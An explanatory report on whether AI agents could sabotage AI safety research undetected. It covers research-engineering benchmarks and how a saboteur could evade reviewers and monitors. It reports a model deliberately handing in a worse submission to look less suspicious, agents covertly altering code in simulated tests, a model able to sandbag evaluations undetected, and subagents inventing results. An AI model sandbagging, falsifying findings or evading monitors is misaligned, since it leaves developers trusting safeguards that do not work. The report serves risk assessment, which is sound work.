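# Whether current AI agents are capable and coherent enough to sabotage research undetected

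## What undetected research sabotage is and what it would take

Research sabotage occurs when someone who appears to be doing research deliberately makes it reach a wrong result, a weaker one, or the right one too late. The saboteur may be an AI system, since AI developers now give existing systems much of the coding and experimentation behind new ones, including experiments that test whether a system is safe. A system that repeatedly corrupted those experiments without being noticed could leave its developers relying on protections that do not work. Whether today's systems can do this is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how skilled and reliable they are, how steadily they pursue a goal, and how well they conceal what they are doing.

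A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command based on that output. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools (such as a terminal or a file editor), some form of memory, and sometimes repeated attempts at the same task. Most current models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. The transcript of a run records, in order, the instructions, the chain of thought if the developer keeps it, each command and its output, and the closing message. An overseer who was not watching the run has little evidence beyond the transcript and the files the agent leaves behind.

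A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task exceeds that limit, the scaffold usually replaces the older text with a summary. A new session starts with none of the earlier text unless someone passes notes along. A developer may also run hundreds of copies of one model at once on unrelated tasks. An agent that works on a project for a month is therefore more like a series of temporary workers, each reading the previous one's notes, than a single employee.

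Agents already play a large part in AI research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company uses its model Claude Mythos Preview across research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with a person closely involved and sometimes not. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. People still check much of this work, and whether an agent could sabotage it undetected depends partly on how much they check and how well.

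### What counts as sabotage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage as an AI model's autonomous use of powerful access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Its example is a model that changes the findings of a piece of safety research, either "inadvertently" or because it has dangerous goals of its own.

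The word "inadvertently" makes this too broad for this report. An agent that misreads a column of data and reports the wrong number damages the research without needing any skill at concealment. Anthropic narrowed its scope two months later, in the April update, to exclude "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people, though it still counted harm that a misaligned action causes as a side effect.

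*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter definition. In its experiment, a human expert sabotaged real AI safety projects, and auditors were asked to tell the sabotaged versions from the honest ones. The auditors' instructions defined sabotage as any deliberate action that would lead an experiment to an incorrect "topline" result, meaning its headline answer to the research question. Mistakes that the researcher caught and corrected did not count, nor did messy code or reasonable errors that left the headline answer standing. The saboteur also did lesser damage, such as wasting budget or weakening a secondary finding. There is good reason to count such damage as sabotage too, because a safety project also fails if it reaches the right answer half a year late or states it too weakly for anyone to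 act on it.

Honest error and sabotage can produce the same wrong number, but a saboteur introduces or keeps an error because of the conclusion it supports. An honest bug may favour either conclusion, and an honest researcher who finds it will fix it. Because AI research is full of honest bugs, a reviewer who finds one learns little about intent, which is a large part of why undetected sabotage is conceivable.

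Cheating to get a higher score also differs from sabotage. Agents sometimes write code that passes a test without solving the underlying problem, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. This can corrupt a result, but the agent is trying to succeed, or appear to succeed, at its task, so it inflates whatever score the grader looks at. A saboteur may need to lower that score. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 excluded test-hardcoding from its analysis, along with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

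Sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, partly overlaps with research sabotage. A model that sandbags on research tasks is sabotaging the research, whereas one that sandbags on a test of its own skills hides its ability and distorts only research conclusions about itself. Real behaviour does not always fit neatly into either category. In one test of AI research skill, Anthropic found a transcript in which Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good scores and deliberately handed in a worse one to look less suspicious. The model's behaviour involved cheating, underperformance and concealment, but it was not aimed at a research conclusion.

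### Ability and inclination

To cause harm in this way, a model has to attempt the harmful act and succeed. Anthropic assesses a model's inclination to try separately from whether it would succeed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues provide evidence of inclination from simulated high-stakes scenarios, in which agents covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. Shenoy and colleagues write that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

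The question here is whether an agent that aimed to sabotage research could do so without anyone noticing. Researchers usually study this by instructing a model to pursue a hidden task or by having a person stand in for the model, so a high success rate in their experiments is not evidence that any model would attempt sabotage unprompted. They measure what is generally called covert capability, the ability to act against overseers' wishes without leaving evidence the overseers would notice. Above a certain level, called the capability threshold, overseers can no longer rely on a model's incapacity as a reason to expect safety.

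A developer who has watched a model for months and seen nothing wrong has evidence that its aims are harmless only if the model could not have hidden harmful ones. Anthropic concludes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous, coherent goals. One of the three claims behind that conclusion is that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the company's assessment. A mistake about what the model can do would therefore also weaken part of the evidence about what it is inclined to do.

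### An invented project

Suppose a developer has a training method meant to make models less likely to deceive their users, and asks an agent to find out whether it works. The agent has to train two copies of a small model, one with the method and one without, test both on the same few hundred conversations, count the deceptive answers and write up the result. The method actually does nothing. The untreated copy deceives in 20 per cent of the conversations and the treated copy in 19 per cent, a difference that chance would explain. In its write-up, the agent reports the figures as 20 and 8 per cent.

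The developer now adopts the method for its next large model and shelves a rival method that might have worked. Later teams cite the finding and build on it. When the large model behaves well in testing, people credit the training and see less need for other precautions. Anthropic describes a similar route to harm, in which subtle misrepresentations compound over time until the developer places unwarranted trust in a safeguard that the model later exploits. Anthropic judges that most of the harm from this kind of sabotage is reversible if someone catches it reasonably quickly, so the amount of harm depends in large part on how long the false result goes undetected.

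The opposite falsehood would be harder to notice. If the method had worked but been reported as a failure, the developer would have dropped a good safeguard and probably never returned to it. Sabotage can also do harm by delaying research. In February Anthropic judged that selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time it takes to implement a particular experiment or safeguard. The 2025 pilot report had put the limit at a tripling. Both estimates depend on people having taken part in and reviewed every critical stage, which Anthropic expects to change.

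### What the saboteur would need

To make the project reach a false result and keep it from being corrected, an agent would first need enough research skill to predict the correct result. It would have to foresee that the method has no effect, and also judge what size of effect colleagues would believe. They might accept a drop from 20 per cent to 8, for example, but recheck the data if the drop were to zero. Shenoy and colleagues' human saboteur already knew the answer, having run each experiment honestly first. They concede that a real AI saboteur might know less, and that targeted sabotage may be limited by how predictable experiments are. An agent without this skill can still damage the research, but it can't control what result the damage produces.

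The agent must also execute reliably over the whole length of the task. Researchers often express this as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A saboteur needs more than ordinary task success, because it must do both the assigned work and the sabotage, and a slip in either may draw attention. Anthropic counted ordinary mistakes by Opus 4.6, such as date arithmetic errors and accidental file deletions, as indirect evidence that the model was not reliable enough to conceal hidden goals across many monitored interactions.

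Repetition makes sabotage harder to hide. If reviewers have a 5 per cent chance of recognising each hostile act, and the chances are independent, then the probability that twenty acts all go unrecognised is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. For a hundred acts it is below 1 per cent. If the chance per act is only 1 per cent, the figures are 82 per cent for twenty acts and 37 per cent for a hundred. Even a few detections may end a campaign. Anthropic notes that a handful of unambiguous detected attempts could lead it to withdraw a model from key work, modify it heavily or watch it far more closely. An act that passes for an ordinary bug does the saboteur much less harm.

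The invented project would probably outlast one context window, and a larger research programme would certainly involve many sessions and copies. Behavioural coherence means staying on one course of action through a long task without drifting or contradicting oneself. Goal coherence means pursuing the same aim across separate tasks, sessions and copies, and an agent could have behavioural coherence without it. Anthropic calls a model coherently misaligned if it is one broadly consistent agent across most of its work, and calls misalignment context-dependent if it appears only under particular, perhaps rare, conditions. Anthropic treats these as the ends of a spectrum and expects more danger near the coherent end, partly because a model there could take a small step in one place to prepare for a larger one elsewhere.

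Copies that share an aim must still share a plan or each work it out independently. Anthropic considers both difficult. Sessions exchange messages through plain-text channels, such as code and internal posts, which people and automatic monitors read. If an elaborate plan spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, a human operator would probably come across it. Shared memory between sessions would make coordination easier for the agent, but it would also give overseers another text to inspect.

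A saboteur that works out its plan in the chain of thought leaves evidence of it in the transcript. Anthropic distinguishes two abilities that would help it avoid this. Opaque reasoning takes place inside the network and does not appear in the chain of thought. Secret-keeping is the ability to act on something without mentioning it. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a model that is given a code word and told never to reveal it, even in its reasoning. This task takes hardly any thought but requires control over what the model writes. How much opaque reasoning a saboteur needs depends on the plan. Choosing a believable false result, anticipating the reviewers' checks and keeping the write-up consistent with the data seem to require several steps of thought in sequence, and models do that kind of reasoning much better when they write it out.

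Agents normally get difficult tasks right by trial and error, such as running code, reading the error and running it again. The transcript would record a saboteur's failed attempts, so it has to get the sabotage right without practice, and usually without learning whether its last attempt aroused suspicion. Anthropic gives the loss of open trial and error as one reason to expect agents to perform worse at sabotage than at most other complex tasks. A saboteur also has to choose when to act. Anthropic uses the phrase "careful and decisive action" for the ability to tell good opportunities from bad ones, pass up the bad ones and succeed when it acts on a good one.

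Finally, the sabotaged result has to survive review. In the invented project, a colleague might read the code, an automatic monitor might scan the transcript, and another team might repeat the experiment because the finding was important. Anthropic says that in its own research it avoids relying too heavily on any single result, and adds lines of investigation as it relies more on a finding. It also expects monitoring to work less well when an AI suggests hypotheses or interprets results than when it writes code. The quality of a review depends on its detection rate (the share of sabotaged work it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of honest work it flags). A review that flags nearly everything has a high detection rate but is of little use, because nobody can act on so many flags.

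### Three forms of sabotage

Few plans need all of these abilities in full. One-off sabotage is a single harmful act. Targeted sabotage is a sustained effort against one project, like the falsified test of the training method. Diffuse sabotage is slight underperformance across many tasks, such as somewhat more bugs than necessary, slower experiments and less promising ideas. Anthropic rates routes to harm in its reports by how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity). It rates diffuse sandbagging on safety research as high in frequency and low in complexity, and targeted sabotage of that research as the reverse. Anthropic's targeted category covers a small set of well-chosen acts, so it also includes a single act if that act is difficult enough. The entries below extend those ratings to the separate abilities by inference,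 and nobody has measured them in this form.

| Demand | One-off | Targeted | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skill | Enough to find one act that matters | High: the agent must foresee the true result and a believable false one | Low for any single task |
| Reliable execution | For one act only | High, through every stage of the project | Low per task, but the overall error rate must stay close to normal |
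| Same aim across sessions | None | Needed when the project outlasts a session | High: most sessions and copies must lean the same way |
| Planning that does not show | Little if the act is simple | High | Little where the way to do badly is obvious |
| Correct action without practice | Once | Repeatedly, at the moments that count | Slight, since a failed attempt looks like a poor day's work |
| A result that survives review | One act must pass | The finding must withstand checks and replication | Each piece must look ordinary, and so must the pattern |

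Anthropic concluded in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) that what it knew of Opus 4's abilities gave strong reassurance about harms that would require long, highly reliable execution while evading detection, and less reassurance about harms that could follow from one-off acts. It felt least able to rule out a leak of its confidential information, which would take neither sophistication nor persistence but was also the route to harm furthest removed from direct catastrophe. Anthropic presented the exercise as practice for possible later obligations, and published the report with an independent review by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

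The inference is sound, because a plan with many difficult steps gives an unreliable agent many chances to fail visibly. But it applies best to targeted sabotage, and it needs fresh measurements for every new model because the limits on what agents can do reliably keep changing. In 2025 Anthropic called Opus 4 unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. By April 2026 it was describing Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, on many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days.

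The argument is also weaker for diffuse sabotage. Diffuse sabotage takes many acts, which should give overseers more chances to catch it, but each act is easy and resembles an honest mistake, so repetition adds much less to the risk of detection. Anthropic rates monitoring as only weak protection against this form and relies mainly on its finding that the model is unlikely to be inclined to attempt it. An earlier trial of Anthropic's auditing tools also suggests that such sabotage is hard to detect. An automated auditor examined ten models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly in various ways, and it missed three. One of the three was passively sandbagging on research in a way that was easy to mistake for ordinary weakness.

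## Research-engineering ability on RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench

Much of the research skill a saboteur would need is research engineering, which means writing code, training models and getting experiments to run. Three public benchmarks measure it. On RE-Bench an agent improves machine-learning code, on MLE-bench it attempts past data-science competitions, and on PaperBench it replicates the experiments in a published paper. All three date from 2024 or 2025, and the models first tested on them are now several generations old.

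### RE-Bench

Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended environments, in 2024. In each one, the agent gets a computer, a working but poor starting solution, and instructions to improve it before time runs out. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of tests for data-science agents, describes the aim as lowering either a program's run time or a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error). Either can always go a little lower, so there is no correct answer at which to stop.

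One environment, Optimize LLM Foundry, starts from a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data). The agent has to make the script run faster without changing what it does. It reads the code, looks for wasted work, makes a change and times the script again. If the change breaks the training or alters the resulting model, the agent has to undo it and look elsewhere. It can repeat this cycle many times, and it learns after each round whether it has made progress.

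Seconds of run time can't be averaged with units of prediction error, so METR puts all seven environments on one scale. The starting solution scores 0, and a strong reference solution that an expert wrote beforehand scores 1:

normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose the starting script takes 400 seconds and the reference takes 100 (both figures are invented). If the score counts halvings of the runtime, the reference's two halvings earn a score of 1. An agent that gets the script down to 200 seconds has halved the runtime once and scores 0.5. An agent that reaches 50 seconds has halved it three times and scores 1.5, since scores can exceed the reference's.

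For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above 0 in 82 per cent of attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24 per cent. With two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents led early because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, who may spend much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code. The experts then gained more than the agents from each further hour, probably because they understood the problem better as they went on. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so an agent could spend them on sixteen two-hour runs and keep the best, but no run could build on what the agent had found in another.

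Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench. Google DeepMind left out two environments that need internet access and ran the model 24 times on each of the other five, with two hours per attempt. To estimate the best score from sixteen attempts, it drew random samples of 16 runs and took the best score in each. In the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one and never sees its score. It could not have picked out its best attempt, so Google DeepMind averaged the scores for that environment instead. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as its predecessors on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same as them on the other three. The overall result remained well below Google DeepMind's alert level, which gives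 early warning that a model may be able to automate the work of a whole research team.

That was in November 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* tabulates pass-or-fail results from the logs that METR released with its time-horizon measurements. It includes a stronger model from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 0.97. This appears to be its average pass rate over the seven environments. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.45. On this measure RE-Bench is close to saturated, and developers have released stronger models since. However, a pass rate saturates sooner than the normalised score because it ignores how far an agent exceeds the pass mark. The 0.97 therefore can't be compared with the experts' scores from 2024 or with Google DeepMind's.

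### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The agent receives a competition's description and data, and must train a model and submit a file of predictions for test examples whose answers it can't see. In the standard set-up, it has 24 hours and one graphics processor. It can check whether its file is valid, but not how well its predictions score.

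The grading program scores each submission with the competition's own metric, finds where it would have placed on the human leaderboard, and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10 per cent in a competition with a thousand teams or more, but only the top 40 per cent in one with fewer than 250. The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. A perfect score would be extraordinary, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions when the benchmark came out. The comparison with humans is uneven because human entrants often had weeks or months, agents can use methods developed since the contest, and Chan and colleagues had to make new test sets where Kaggle had not released the originals.

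The best agent in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, and it won medals in 16.9 per cent of attempts. Results depended heavily on the scaffold. The older model GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 per cent of attempts in AIDE, but in only 4.4 and 0.8 per cent in two general-purpose scaffolds, which often ended the run early, sometimes within minutes. Agents also overloaded the machine's memory and rarely considered how long their code would take to run. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second graphics processor and found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use it. These were weaknesses of 2024 agents, but performance still depends on the scaffold. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can perform dramatically differently from one scaffold to another.

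Repeated attempts raise the score as well. Chan and colleagues measured this with a statistic called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a competition wins a medal. If an agent has made *n* runs and won a medal in *c* of them, the estimate for that competition is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. An agent that won a medal in one run out of 16 would have a 6 per cent chance with a single attempt and a 50 per cent chance with eight. Averaged over all the competitions, o1-preview went from 16.9 per cent with one attempt to 34.1 per cent with eight. That is much less than luck alone would give. If the agent had had the same 16.9 per cent chance in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won a medal in about 77 per cent of them. Its successes must have been concentrated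 in certain competitions that it could win fairly often, with many others that it almost never won.

Contamination is a more awkward problem, because winning solutions to Kaggle competitions are public and a model may have read them during training. The rules forbid agents from looking solutions up, and Chan and colleagues disqualified any submission whose code was more than 60 per cent similar to a leading public notebook. To check for subtler effects, they measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition's pages, using the probability it gave to their wording, and found no correlation with its results. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and the medal rate hardly changed (8.4 per cent against 8.5). They tested only GPT-4o this way and did not guarantee the same result for later models, whose training data can include two more years of public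 discussion of the competitions and of the benchmark itself.

Scores have risen a lot. The 2026 figures in the table come from four sources. Wizwand's *Machine learning engineering on MLE-bench (All)* and *machine learning engineering* collect published results. *Agentic & self-improvement advances*, the weakest of the four, is an automated news digest. In Orze (2026), a team reports on its own agent framework.

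| System | Competitions | Any medal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview in AIDE (2024) | All 75 | 16.9% | Chan and colleagues |
| R&D-Agent | All 75 | 35.1% | Wizwand |
| Leeroo | All 75 | 50.7% | Wizwand |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Apparently all 75 | 56.4% | *Agentic & self-improvement advances* |
| EvoMaster | The 22 easiest | 75.8% | Wizwand |
| Orze | The 22 easiest | 90.9% | Orze |

MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 easiest competitions, for which an experienced engineer would need less than two hours to find a sensible solution, excluding the time spent training models. Many groups run only these because one pass through the full set takes 1,800 GPU-hours. The Lite set is near saturation, but Orze's figure works out at 20 medals out of 22 in a single run, and OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page recommends at least three runs because agents' results vary so much. Agents still have room to improve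 on the full set, where Leeroo's results work out at 15 medals in the 22 easy competitions, 17 in the 38 of medium difficulty and 6 in the 15 hardest.

All of the 2026 entries are systems built to do well at this kind of task, so the scores reflect the scaffold as well as the model. Orze used Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, which suggests that the newest models could score higher in the same framework. Higher scores might not show a better understanding of machine learning, however. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduced a rival benchmark, objects that MLE-bench emphasises managing data, organising runs and formatting submissions, and so may draw attention away from that understanding.

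### PaperBench

PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of the three to a research project. It asks agents to replicate, from scratch, the experiments in 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent receives the paper and clarifications from its authors. It may search the web but may not consult the authors' code. It must produce a code repository with one script that runs everything. The evaluators then run that script on a fresh machine to distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent wrote in by hand.

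Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top requirement is that the submission reproduces the paper's main contributions. This is divided into the individual contributions, then into more specific requirements, until each is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such requirements, which a submission either passes or fails. Each concerns whether the code appears correct, whether the script actually ran it, or whether the outcome matches the paper. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors and weighted every branch by importance. A branch's score is the weighted average of the branches beneath it. If a paper had a main experiment with weight 3 and a side experiment with weight 1, an agent that met half of the main experiment's requirements and all of the side experiment's would score (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4,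 or 62.5 per cent. The agent never sees the rubric and has to work out from the paper what is worth replicating.

An expert would need tens of hours to grade one submission, so Starace and colleagues used a language model instead. The model is given the paper, the rubric and the most relevant files, and marks each requirement as pass or fail. To measure its error rate, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts. The grader they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed with the human verdict 83 per cent of the time, so about one verdict in six was wrong. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were right with the share of true passes it found, was also 0.83. Over hundreds of requirements, random errors would largely cancel out, but a consistently lenient grader would inflate every score. The comparison did not include submissions designed to fool the grader,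 and Starace and colleagues called for later work to test graders against them.

The best agent in the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent and the other models scored below 10. Most of them often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. A second scaffold that kept agents working until time ran out raised o1's score to 24.4 per cent but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 16.1. The agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, against a limit of 12 hours, which suggests that few of them attempted the experiments in full.

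PaperBench's human baseline came from eight people who held or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. Three of them attempted each of four papers, and only the best of the three continued after a week. On the three papers for which the comparison ran its full length, the best human attempts scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6 per cent. The agent was ahead at first, gained little after the first hour, and fell behind the humans after about a day, a pattern similar to that on RE-Bench.

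These results are old, and it is hard to say where full PaperBench scores stand now. Running one agent once through all 20 papers cost about 8,000 dollars in 2025, before grading, so Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it or checking its results (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, 2025). On Code-Dev o1 scored 43.4 per cent, and its scores there correlated only weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full benchmark. As of April 2026, the best Code-Dev result in Wizwand's *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)* was 64.1 per cent, from HiRAS running a Claude Sonnet model. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* has a single entry, 63.5 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It does not specify the variant, but the score is probably from Code-Dev too, because it is so close to the best result there.

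Neither figure shows that agents have overtaken the humans, who scored 41.4 per cent, because the humans' code had to run and produce the right results. A score in the sixties on Code-Dev is also some way from saturation. Contamination may be worse than it was, because the papers are now two years old. In 2025 Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for models to have absorbed the authors' code, but warned that this might change.

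### From research skill to sabotage skill

The argument for treating these scores as evidence about sabotage is that an agent that can lower a model's loss knows which parts of the training govern it, and could use that knowledge to raise it. Making a result worse is easier than making it better, since most careless changes to working code will do it. But the saboteur in the invented project had to predict the true result and aim for a particular false one. None of the three benchmarks gives an agent credit for producing a chosen wrong value. The Scaling Law Experiment comes closest to testing the foresight this requires, because the agent must predict how a large training run will turn out without a score to guide it. Gemini 3 Pro's gain in that environment is therefore more relevant to sabotage than its gain in speeding up a script.

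In the same report, Google DeepMind says that outside evaluators tested Gemini 3 Pro directly on sabotaging AI research and found it more capable than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently successful at complex, multi-step sabotage. Research and sabotage ability both rose in this model, which fits the symmetry argument, but one model is weak evidence and Google DeepMind gives no figures for the sabotage tests.

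Retries explain much of the gap between the two abilities. An agent that finds a good solution in one attempt out of five will find at least one in sixteen attempts about 97 per cent of the time, and a best-of-sixteen score counts only the best attempt. A saboteur can't practise unseen, so it needs to succeed on one attempt, and a best-of-sixteen score overstates its chance of that, often by a wide margin. The headline rate on MLE-bench is a better guide because it averages over single runs, but within each run AIDE still spends the whole 24 hours producing and testing one solution after another before it submits anything.

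A benchmark also usually gives an agent better feedback than a saboteur would get. In most RE-Bench environments, agents can measure their progress exactly. On MLE-bench, an agent doesn't see its final score, but it can estimate how well it is doing by holding out part of its training data. PaperBench gives agents no comparable way to check their progress, and in 2025 agents often declared themselves finished on it when they were not. A saboteur would have no program to measure how suspicious its work looks to a reviewer, and an agent could be excellent at improving a visible score but still judge this poorly.

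None of the scores depends on stealth, so an agent could discuss plans for sabotage at length in its chain of thought without losing points. The PaperBench grader receives the submission and its output, but not the transcript of the agent's work. Chan and colleagues scanned the logs for broken rules, and Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden websites, but neither team was looking for an agent that worked towards a false conclusion.

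The benchmarks also leave out most of the judgement about which results matter. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle competitions come with clean data and a clear measure of success, whereas in real AI research deciding what to measure is often part of the problem. PaperBench tests more of this judgement, because an agent with limited time does better if it guesses which experiments carry the most weight. But the agent works from a finished paper, in which the important claims have already been chosen and written down. A saboteur would have to recognise, while a project was still under way, which of its many results colleagues were going to rely on.

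High scores may not carry over to other fields either. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia et al., 2026) tested three scaffolds that had done well on MLE-bench (AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent) on medical-imaging competitions, using GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts, which Kenia et al. attribute to gaps in both domain knowledge and engineering. AI safety research is much closer than medical imaging to what these models know best, so such poor results are unlikely there. But the result is evidence against treating medal rates as a measure of general research skill.

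Low scores used to be more informative than high ones, because developers could cite them as a reason for confidence. Google DeepMind, for example, judged that a model was unlikely to accelerate AI progress much while its RE-Bench score remained low. It also regards its research-skill thresholds as a more mature way to manage the risk of misaligned models than its newer tests of stealth. Low scores are far better evidence against targeted sabotage than against diffuse sabotage, and only if they reflect the model's real ability. GPT-4o's scores varied tenfold across scaffolds, so a poor set-up can hide much of a model's ability. Sandbagging could hide it too. Google DeepMind checked for sandbagging and found no examples in Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its newest model, in adversarial tests, could underperform in evaluations without detection. A low score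 from such a model would be much weaker evidence of inability than the same score from o1.

The strongest agents are getting fewer low scores on short, well-specified engineering tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) found that an improved version of CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce a paper's results using its original code, still helped to measure reliability and efficiency after accuracy had saturated. A saboteur with one attempt would depend on reliability, and the pattern in o1-preview's medals suggests that reliability varies sharply from task to task. An agent with that profile could stick to the kinds of project it nearly always gets right if it knew which those were, but none of the three benchmarks measures whether agents know this.

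## How far agents can carry out a whole research project

The three public benchmarks set the question and the criteria for success in advance. A researcher running a whole project has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle them and when to abandon an approach. Targeted sabotage requires much of the understanding needed to make those decisions.

### Two unpublished papers

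*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole projects with a method called shadow evaluation. The agent received the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so it could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

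Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first is about whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The goal of the other is a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

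Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional credit for graphics processors, and web access. It could delegate work to subagents (other copies of the model) and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The team fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the original deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no advice on the research questions.

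The agents handled the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Nine of the 11 collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6.

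The work went wrong once the first hypotheses ran into trouble. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on artificial data, and did not change its approach in the 110 hours left before its original deadline. It argued that no detector of the kind requested could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent did propose a different detector that beat two established methods on artificial data, but on real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5.

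Kirgis and colleagues identify five faults. The agents misjudged the standard for a publishable paper, and they responded to reviewers' criticism of an experiment's design by adding caveats instead of designing a better one. They did not start again after an approach failed. They used less than half their model budget, and they lost track of explicit instructions, including the page limit.

The agents' handling of criticism is especially relevant to sabotage, because a saboteur needs to predict which weakness in a result would make a colleague suspicious. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. But the agents treated the most damaging objections as no more important than the minor ones, and put too much weight on a lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

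Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught all five. The agents also tended to drop appealing claims when the evidence went against them. The poor papers therefore seem to result from weak judgement rather than deliberate underperformance.

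The sample is very small. The team made five runs on two papers, and the original authors formally graded only two of the runs. Two others were pilots with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and they produced papers too poor to send out. The fifth used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to work on the detector question. The agent found real data to work with, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days and also ended with a weak negative result.

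The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, a bias they disclose. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative result. These problems are unlikely to explain scores as low as 1 and 2, but two papers are too few to tell how often agents would fail on other questions.

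### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

AI developers can observe far more research by agents than outside teams can, but they are assessing their own products. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from" able to fully automate research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

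METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the answers were less clear than that. Five of the 16 at first chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never gave a direct answer to the original question. The lowest answer was "<50% chance", so someone who put the probability at 45 per cent counted the same as someone who put it at zero.

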